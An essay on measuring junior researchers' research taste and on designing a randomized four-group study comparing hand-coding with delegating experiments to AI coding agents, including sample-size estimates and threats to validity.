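Suppose five packages are faulty and five are sound. A junior who flags all ten scores 100% − 100% = 0%. One who flags three faulty packages and one sound package scores 60% − 20% = 40%. The junior should also have to say what is wrong with each flagged package, because they could flag a faulty one by guessing.

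The errors need to be findable. In the *DiscoveryAgent* trial, reviewers with only the paper and the code found almost nothing, and a test that hard can't distinguish stronger reviewers from weaker ones. It would make sense to try the packages on experienced researchers first and keep the errors that about half of them find. The set should also mix coding errors with leaked data and unfair baselines, so that scores don't depend only on how much code someone has debugged.

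A harder problem is that people who know there may be a bug will look for one. Wen and colleagues used this tendency to clean their data. They paid annotators $3 for each mistake they caught in someone else's work and deducted $3 from whoever had made it, and over four rounds the share of labels that checkers found to be wrong fell from 11% to 2.5%. In ordinary research, nobody announces that a graph may be wrong. To test whether juniors become suspicious without a warning, examiners could ask, "What would you conclude from this, and what would you do next?" and give credit to those who want to check the result before they believe it. This probably works for only the first package or two, because juniors will soon guess what the test is about.

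### Rating proposals and predicting mentors

Experts can also rate juniors' research proposals without knowing who wrote them. This tests more of taste than the other measures do, including the ability to judge whether a question is worth asking. However, there is good evidence that such ratings predict little about how the research will turn out.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some from human experts and some from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts had already rated the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from. Si and colleagues randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and writing a short paper. Other experts then rated the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

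| Source of ideas | Effectiveness, before | Effectiveness, after | Overall, before | Overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI (24 ideas) | 6.00 | 4.13 | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Human experts (19 ideas) | 4.83 | 4.78 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas were rated clearly higher than the human ideas as proposals, but lost that lead once people carried them out. They then scored lower than the human ideas, which could be chance, but their scores had also dropped more, and that difference was statistically significant on every measure. Reviewers of the proposals had mostly assumed that the method would work, and they overlooked weak baselines and high computing costs that were obvious in the finished papers.

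The correlations are even more worrying for measuring taste. Overall ratings before and after the work correlated at only 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. Each figure comes from about twenty ideas with a few reviewers per idea, and such noise makes correlations look weaker than they are. Still, a junior researcher whose proposals get high marks may just be good at writing proposals, or may have had an AI system write them. Requiring unassisted writing in a fixed format would reduce this problem. Having an agent run a small version of each proposal and score the results would be better still, provided somebody checks the code.

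Expert raters may also disagree because they value different things. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked quantum computing researchers to choose between research proposals and found that some had opposite preferences about the same pair. One person may care most about novelty and another about how widely a method applies. Averaging their ratings would penalize a junior researcher who shares either person's strong preferences. But when raters disagree about whether a baseline is fair, usually someone is wrong.

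Predicting a mentor's judgment started as a way to practice taste. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Chris Olah (2021) suggests listing research ideas, having a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discussing the disagreements. Olah notes that testing an idea properly often takes months, and considers asking a mentor a faster substitute. Nanda's version is to predict the mentor's advice before hearing it. To turn this into a test, one could record predictions of the mentor's ratings and measure whether they are more accurate than always guessing the mentor's average.

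This is quick and covers strategic decisions, but it measures agreement with one person. Juniors who talk to the mentor more or have learned the mentor's pet topics will do better. Replacing the mentor with researchers the juniors have never met would help. The mentor may also be wrong. Olah quotes the researcher Christian Szegedy, who says most of his errors came from listening to respected mentors' criticism. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people whose mentors were right to object are less likely to talk about it.

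### Judgment that takes years to check

None of these tests can quickly show whether a junior picks directions that turn out to matter. *IdeaTaste* partly addresses this by comparing proposals with what a research community later publishes. That takes months rather than years, but it rewards juniors for anticipating fashions. A junior who saw early that a popular line of work was unproductive would score poorly.

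A dated log of research ideas is a slower way to measure taste, but it is harder to fudge. Nicholas Carlini, in *my research logfile*, published his old notes on ideas for attacking machine learning systems, stopping at 2019 so that he could judge them with hindsight. He had carried out only about one in five of the ideas he thought good enough to write down. The rest can also help measure taste, because other people sometimes try them. One of Olah's exercises is to watch for this and compare the results with what one expected. Junior researchers could keep such a log from their first month, with a probability beside each idea, and give a sealed copy to someone else so that nobody can remove the embarrassing entries.

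### A small set of tests

A practical version could fit into two supervised days without AI:

- About 60 forecasts of small, unpublished experiments, scored for both skill and discrimination.
- Ten results packages, half of them faulty, with the first one presented as an ordinary result to interpret.
- Twenty choices between two experiments, using pairs in which the results have shown which one was more informative.
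- A sealed list of ten research ideas with predictions, for outside researchers to rate now and for everyone to revisit in two or three years.

The scores should stay separate, because a single total would hide the difference if people who write their own code become better at finding errors and people who delegate it become better at forecasting. Experienced researchers and complete beginners should take the tests before junior researchers do. If the experienced group doesn't do clearly better, the tests don't measure taste, or at least not the part that people learn from experience.

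Even a good version would miss a lot. Every item gives juniors a question someone else chose, but much of taste lies in noticing questions no one has asked, such as why a graph has an odd bump. Two days is too short to show whether someone gives up on a failing project at the right time or has the conviction to continue with a good one. The sealed list may eventually provide some evidence about strategic taste, but ten ideas per person is a small sample, and by the time the results are known, the juniors will have learned from many other things.

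## What study could settle the question?

Giving coding agents to half of a group of junior researchers and comparing everyone's taste afterwards couldn't settle the dispute, because an agent both writes the code and lets the junior run more experiments. If both halves did equally well, that could mean that coding and extra experiments both do little for taste, or that the agent users lost as much by not coding as they gained from seeing more results. Shen and Tamkin avoided this problem by giving everyone the same two tasks, but a study of research taste can't do that, because the iteration view is a claim about the number of experiments.

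### Four groups instead of two

Organizers could separate the two changes by randomly assigning juniors to four groups. *Hand-coders* write and debug their own experiments and run as many as they can. *Free delegators* leave the code to an agent and run as many experiments as they can. *Capped delegators* use the same agent but run no more experiments than the hand-coders. *Hand-coders with extra results* write as many experiments as the hand-coders and also describe further ones for a staff engineer to run with the agent.

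In the sprint imagined earlier, an experiment took seven hours by hand and two and a half with an agent. Two of those hours went into planning the experiment and reading the result. At these speeds, a training period of about 160 hours would work out roughly as follows.

| Group | Handwritten experiments | Delegated experiments | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coders | 23 | 0 | 160 |
| Free delegators | 0 | 64 | 160 |
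| Capped delegators | 0 | 23 | 58 |
| Hand-coders with extra results | 23 | 41 | 243 |

Hand-coders and capped delegators see the same number of results, so a difference between them shows what juniors learn from writing the code. Free delegators run 41 more experiments than capped delegators, so comparing those groups shows what the additional experiments teach someone who delegates. Comparing the two hand-coding groups shows what 41 more results teach someone who codes. If the extra results help hand-coders more than delegators, then coding helps people learn from experiments they didn't code, as those who recommend coding by hand first assume. Free delegators and hand-coders with extra results both see 64 results, so comparing them shows whether writing some of the code still helps when examples are plentiful. Mentors will care most about the comparison between free delegators and hand-coders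 without extra results, who spend the same number of hours.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that average scores on a test of taste are 50 for hand-coders, 44 for capped delegators, 56 for free delegators and 62 for hand-coders with extra results. The obvious study, comparing only hand-coders with free delegators, would show that the delegators scored six points higher. A study with all four groups would also show that giving up the coding lowered scores by six points and that the extra experiments raised them by twelve.

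A fixed cap would have to be set before anyone knows how fast the hand-coders will work. One solution is to sort juniors into sets of four with similar scores on an initial test, and assign one from each set to each group. The capped delegator may then start a new experiment only when the hand-coder in the same set has finished one. Similarly, the hand-coder who receives extra results gets enough to keep up with the free delegator in the same set. The staff engineer should hand over everything the agent produces, including the code and any errors, so that these hand-coders don't learn from cleaner results than the free delegators do.

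The hours can't be equal in all four groups, because the time that delegation saves is part of what's in dispute. Capped delegators would need only about seven hours a week for eight weeks, and hand-coders with extra results about thirty. If the capped delegators spent their spare time studying their results, the study would compare an hour of coding with an hour of reflection. To prevent this, organizers could limit planning and reading to two hours per experiment in every group and fill the rest of everyone's week with paid work that involves no research decisions, such as checking labels in a data set.

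### Ten weeks of training

The best participants would be people who can program in Python but have run fewer than ten machine learning experiments. Researchers with years of experience may already have learned whatever coding teaches, and people new to programming would spend the whole study learning syntax.

Ten weeks is a realistic length for the study, since that is how long MATS's summer fellows did research in 2025, according to its *Summer 2025*. The first week could go to the starting test and a small project that everyone codes by hand, the next eight to training and the last to the final tests. Everyone would work with small models that are already trained, so that most experiments take minutes. Each junior would get the same computing budget, enough for 64 such experiments. With a tighter budget, free delegators would have to run smaller experiments than hand-coders, adding another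 difference between the groups.

Every junior would also get an hour a week with a mentor, who would ask what the junior expected, what they found and what they want to do next. Mentors may be tempted to help the hand-coders with their bugs or to give extra advice to whoever seems to be falling behind, so organizers should record the meetings. Ideally, each mentor would take a complete set of four juniors, one from each group, so that no group gets better mentors.

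All four groups should have the same chatbot, which explains concepts but does not write code. Otherwise delegators could ask an AI system about activations while hand-coders had to look them up, and a difference in taste might come from the explanations rather than the coding. It would also make hand-coders less tempted to use a forbidden chatbot.

### Testing with and without AI

In the last week, everyone would take the two days of unassisted tests described in the previous section, then a day of similar tests with the agent. The unassisted tests have to come first because people could learn from the agent. They are also the main measure of what people have learned. In the logic-puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues found that people consistently did worse alone afterwards than their performance with AI suggested.

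The assisted test matters because juniors will have agents in their jobs. If hand-coders have better judgment but it makes no difference when an agent is available, mentors will want to know. The hand-coders won't have used an agent for two months before this test, so everyone should first take the same short course in using one.

Organizers would repeat the unassisted tests with new questions six months later, though it can be hard to get people to come back. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes a trial in an introductory programming course that solved this problem by making the delayed test a bonus question in the supervised final exam. Students answered it on paper about six weeks after a lesson on using AI for learning. A research program has no exam half a year later, so it would have to pay people to return. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, some fellows get an extension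 of six months or more. They would be easy to find, but the program presumably gives extensions to its stronger fellows, so testing only them could be misleading. Organizers should also ask how much participants used agents during those six months, since nearly everyone will have used them.

The people marking the answers don't have to know which group each junior is in, but the juniors themselves will know. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running trials of how AI affects human performance. They said participants' expectations can influence the results, and that blinding the markers helps only partly. For example, a junior who coded by hand and feels they have wasted ten weeks may not try hard on the final test. Paying the juniors for correct answers would help.

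Organizers should also publish their plan before the first junior starts. Four groups make six pairs, so four tests give 24 comparisons. If training had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. The plan should therefore name a few comparisons that will count. I would compare hand-coders with capped delegators and with free delegators, on both spotting wrong results and forecasting outcomes. The plan should also include the marking scheme, the rules for excluding people and the smallest difference that would matter to a mentor.

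### How many juniors would it take?

The number depends on how large a difference the study should be able to detect. If *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

people. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

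The starting test reduces the number of people the study needs, since some juniors will do well at the end only because they were good to begin with. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.6, the starting test accounts for 0.6², or 36%, of the variation in final scores. Adjusting for it leaves 64%, so the study needs only 64% as many people.

| True difference (*d*) | Per group | Four groups | Per group, with starting test | Four groups, with starting test |
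|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 29 | 116 | 19 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 252 | 40 | 160 |
| 0.3 | 174 | 696 | 112 | 448 |

The first row uses the effect Shen and Tamkin found. They had planned for an effect of 0.85, half of what they saw in their last pilot, so 26 people per group seemed enough. The memory gap in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* was about as large, and was still 0.77 after 48 hours. But these are effects on knowledge of a particular library or program, and an effect on judgment six months later is likely to be smaller.

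Replications in the social and behavioral sciences also typically find effects less than half as large as the originals, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). Detecting half of 0.74, or 0.37, would take 115 people per group without the starting test. For a study of students' ordinary AI use, Fan recommends planning for an effect of 0.1 to 0.2, which requires thousands of participants. A randomized study with strict rules should produce larger differences, but 0.5 is still optimistic.

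An unreliable test increases the number of people needed, because that number has to be divided by the test's reliability. I estimated earlier that a set of 60 forecasts might have a reliability of only 0.63, in which case detecting a true difference of 0.5 would take 100 people per group instead of 63. I also wouldn't expect starting and final scores on such a test to correlate much above 0.63, even if the juniors' ranking hardly changed in between, so the 0.6 in the table is close to the best case.

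*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends a stricter threshold of *p* < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI. With four planned comparisons, this would limit the chance of any false positive to 2%. The study would need about 1.7 times as many people, or 273 instead of 160 to detect a difference of 0.5.

With four groups, organizers can estimate the effect of writing code with fewer people by comparing both hand-coding groups with both delegating groups. Detecting a difference of 0.5 then takes 63 people on each side, or 126 in all, and about 80 in all with the starting test. This estimate is an average, so it could mislead if coding matters a lot to someone who sees 23 results and very little to someone who sees 64. Testing whether coding makes extra results more useful takes twice as many people per group as a comparison of two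 groups, for an effect of the same size.

### Are there enough juniors?

MATS's largest cohort so far, in summer 2026, had 120 fellows. If all of them took part, each group would have 30 people, enough to detect a difference of 0.72, or 0.58 with the starting test. Full participation is unlikely, since fellows join to work on a mentor's project and impress future employers. If a third agreed, the study would need four cohorts of that size to reach 160 people. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so recruitment would take more than a year, or almost four years to detect a difference of 0.3.

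SPAR, a part-time program that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors, offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Recruiting from it would be faster, but its participants work remotely, which makes it much harder to know who wrote their code.

A study of 160 juniors would not be impossibly large, since the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. Cost is probably a bigger obstacle. MATS offers each fellow in its winter 2027 cohort a stipend of $19,200 and $24,000 of computing. At that rate, the stipends alone would come to about $3.1 million, and computing, mentors, housing and the engineer would be extra.

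### Cheating, quitting and talking at dinner

Some hand-coders will secretly use AI, as people did in Shen and Tamkin's pilots. If a quarter of them did so and learned only as much as delegators, a true difference of 0.5 would shrink to 0.375, and the study would need 112 people per group instead of 63. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, notes that participants can use commercial AI tools "after hours", and a ten-week study will give them many chances to do so.

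Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and an amnesty at the end, when people can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. The amnesty seems especially useful, but dropping everyone who confesses could bias the results. The people who cheated may be the ones who struggled most, so those left would be better than average. The main analysis should keep everyone in the group they started in, and a second analysis should leave out anyone who confessed.

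Delegators need supervision during the tests as well. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, students who had been allowed AI while learning were more likely than the others to break the rules on the first test, which was supposed to be unassisted.

Many juniors may refuse to join, as developers did in METR's second trial. One developer who joined finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR has considered assigning each person to work either always or never with AI. This would stop people from holding back certain tasks, but METR expects that even more would refuse to take part. A study of taste would have to assign people this way, because what a junior learns from coding on one task carries over to the next. Good pay would help with recruitment, as would a promise that juniors can use agents freely after ten weeks.

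People who refuse to take part before the groups are assigned mainly limit whom the results apply to, but people who quit afterwards can bias the comparison. Suppose the weakest 15% of hand-coders give up. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the rest is 0.27 standard deviations higher than the average of the full group, even if nobody has learned anything. This is more than half of the effect that a 160-person study is designed to detect. The hand-coded project in the first week should help, because people who can't stand working without an agent can leave before they are assigned to a group. Organizers should also pay separately for the tests and invite those who quit the training to take them.

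Fellows in a residential program share offices and often housing, so they will talk. A hand-coder who hears about a free delegator's experiments every evening gets extra results without running anything. This mostly makes the groups more alike, so it could hide a real difference but is unlikely to create a false one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises matching the unit of assignment to the way people influence one another, which here could mean assigning whole houses to a group. That would be expensive. With *m* people per house and a correlation of *ρ* between housemates' scores, the study needs

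1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

times as many people. With eight people per house and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.7, which turns 160 juniors into 272. Assigning individuals and asking them to note which of the others' results they have discussed seems the better compromise.

The agent may also change during the study. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches all delegators at the same time, the comparison between groups is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing tool. Organizers could avoid this by running an agent on their own computers with a model whose weights are public. That agent would be out of date by the time the fourth cohort finished, so it may be better to keep the same version within each cohort and update it between cohorts.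 Because each cohort would include all four groups, organizers could see whether the gap between groups changes as agents improve.

### Cheaper designs

A program that can't run four groups could have every junior do one project by hand and another with an agent, in random order, and compare each person's scores after the two projects. If those scores correlate at 0.6, about 25 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.5. But taste carries over between projects. Someone who learns to distrust a perfect score in the handwritten project will still distrust it in the delegated one, which shrinks the difference between the two. This design therefore suits questions about a particular project, such as whether juniors can predict the results of follow-up experiments. Comparing the two orders at the end would also provide some evidence on whether coding by hand should come first, but 25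 people are far too few for that comparison.

Organizers can also randomize much smaller units, such as individual experiments. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) describes a five-week study of students practicing with simulated clients. After each session, the student was randomly assigned a way to review it, a median of seven times per student. Students rated sessions 1.29 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they got AI feedback and reflected on individual things they had said than when they got no feedback and reflected on the session as a whole. However, they rated only 91 of 171 sessions, and a feeling of having learned is weak evidence of learning. The same method would work well for testing practices that might let junior researchers keep learning what coding teaches while they delegate it to an agent. Before randomly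 chosen experiments, a junior researcher would have to write down a prediction or explain the agent's code, and a short quiz a week later would test whether this had helped.

Staggered access may be the easiest design for a real program to accept, because everyone gets an agent eventually. The program would randomly assign each junior to get one in week two, four, six or eight. The final test would show how taste varies with the number of weeks spent coding by hand. But juniors who get the agent earlier also run more experiments, so this design has the same flaw as the obvious study. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that companies often introduce new tools in phases and could let researchers use the delays for this kind of study.

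Agent outages give a program a free chance to test how well juniors who usually delegate can judge results without AI. The program could keep a results package with a planted bug ready and hand it out when an agent stops working for an afternoon, so the juniors would have no time to prepare. But an afternoon is too short to teach anyone taste, and many people would just wait for the agent to come back.

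The weakest design compares juniors who trained before agents existed with those who trained later. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) improves on this design by comparing two kinds of mathematics problems from an online learning platform, those AI can easily do for a student and those it can't. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on the first kind fell by 25% relative to the second over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 2% to 44%). The second kind is a comparison group, which the Polish colonoscopy study lacked, but something other than AI could still have affected results on only one kind of problem.

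Cohorts of researchers have changed too much for even this to work well. According to MATS's *Summer 2022*, that cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, or more than four fellows per mentor. The summer 2026 cohort had 1.2 fellows per mentor. If the newer fellows have better taste, closer mentoring could easily be the reason. Nobody seems to have tested the 2022 fellows' taste at the time, and a test today would also measure the effect of four more years of experience.

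### What each result would mean

Similar scores across the groups wouldn't show that training makes no difference. With 40 juniors per group and the starting test, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.35 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. Similar scores would therefore rule out an effect as large as the one in the Trio trial, but not one of 0.3 standard deviations. Mixed results are also likely, as Fan expects research on AI and learning to find effects that vary with the task, the person's expertise and how much of the thinking they do themselves. Fan also argues for deciding in advance what would count as harm or benefit. In the table, results come from the unassisted tests unless otherwise noted, and "level" means that the confidence interval rules out any difference large enough to matter to a mentor.

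| Result | Which view gains | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coders beat both capped and free delegators | Implementation view | Coding teaches something that 41 more experiments don't replace |
| Hand-coders and capped delegators are level, and free delegators beat both | Iteration view | Coding adds little, and extra experiments add a lot |
| Hand-coders beat capped delegators, but free delegators beat hand-coders | Mostly the iteration view | Each handwritten experiment teaches more, but delegating teaches more per hour |
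| Hand-coders with extra results beat everyone | Both, in part | Code and results both seem to teach taste, though this group also trained for the longest |
| Hand-coders are better at spotting wrong results, and free delegators at forecasting | Each view on one skill | Mentors have to decide which skill they need more |
| Hand-coders beat free delegators after ten weeks, but the two are level six months later | Iteration view, slightly | Either the advantage of coding fades or delegators catch up |
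| All four groups improve and are level | Neither | Mentoring, or practice of any kind, may matter more |
| The groups differ only when they can use the agent | Open | The difference may come from practice with the agent |
| No clear differences, with wide confidence intervals | Open | The study was too small |
| Nobody improves on the starting test | Open | Ten weeks may be too short, or the tests may not measure what juniors learn |
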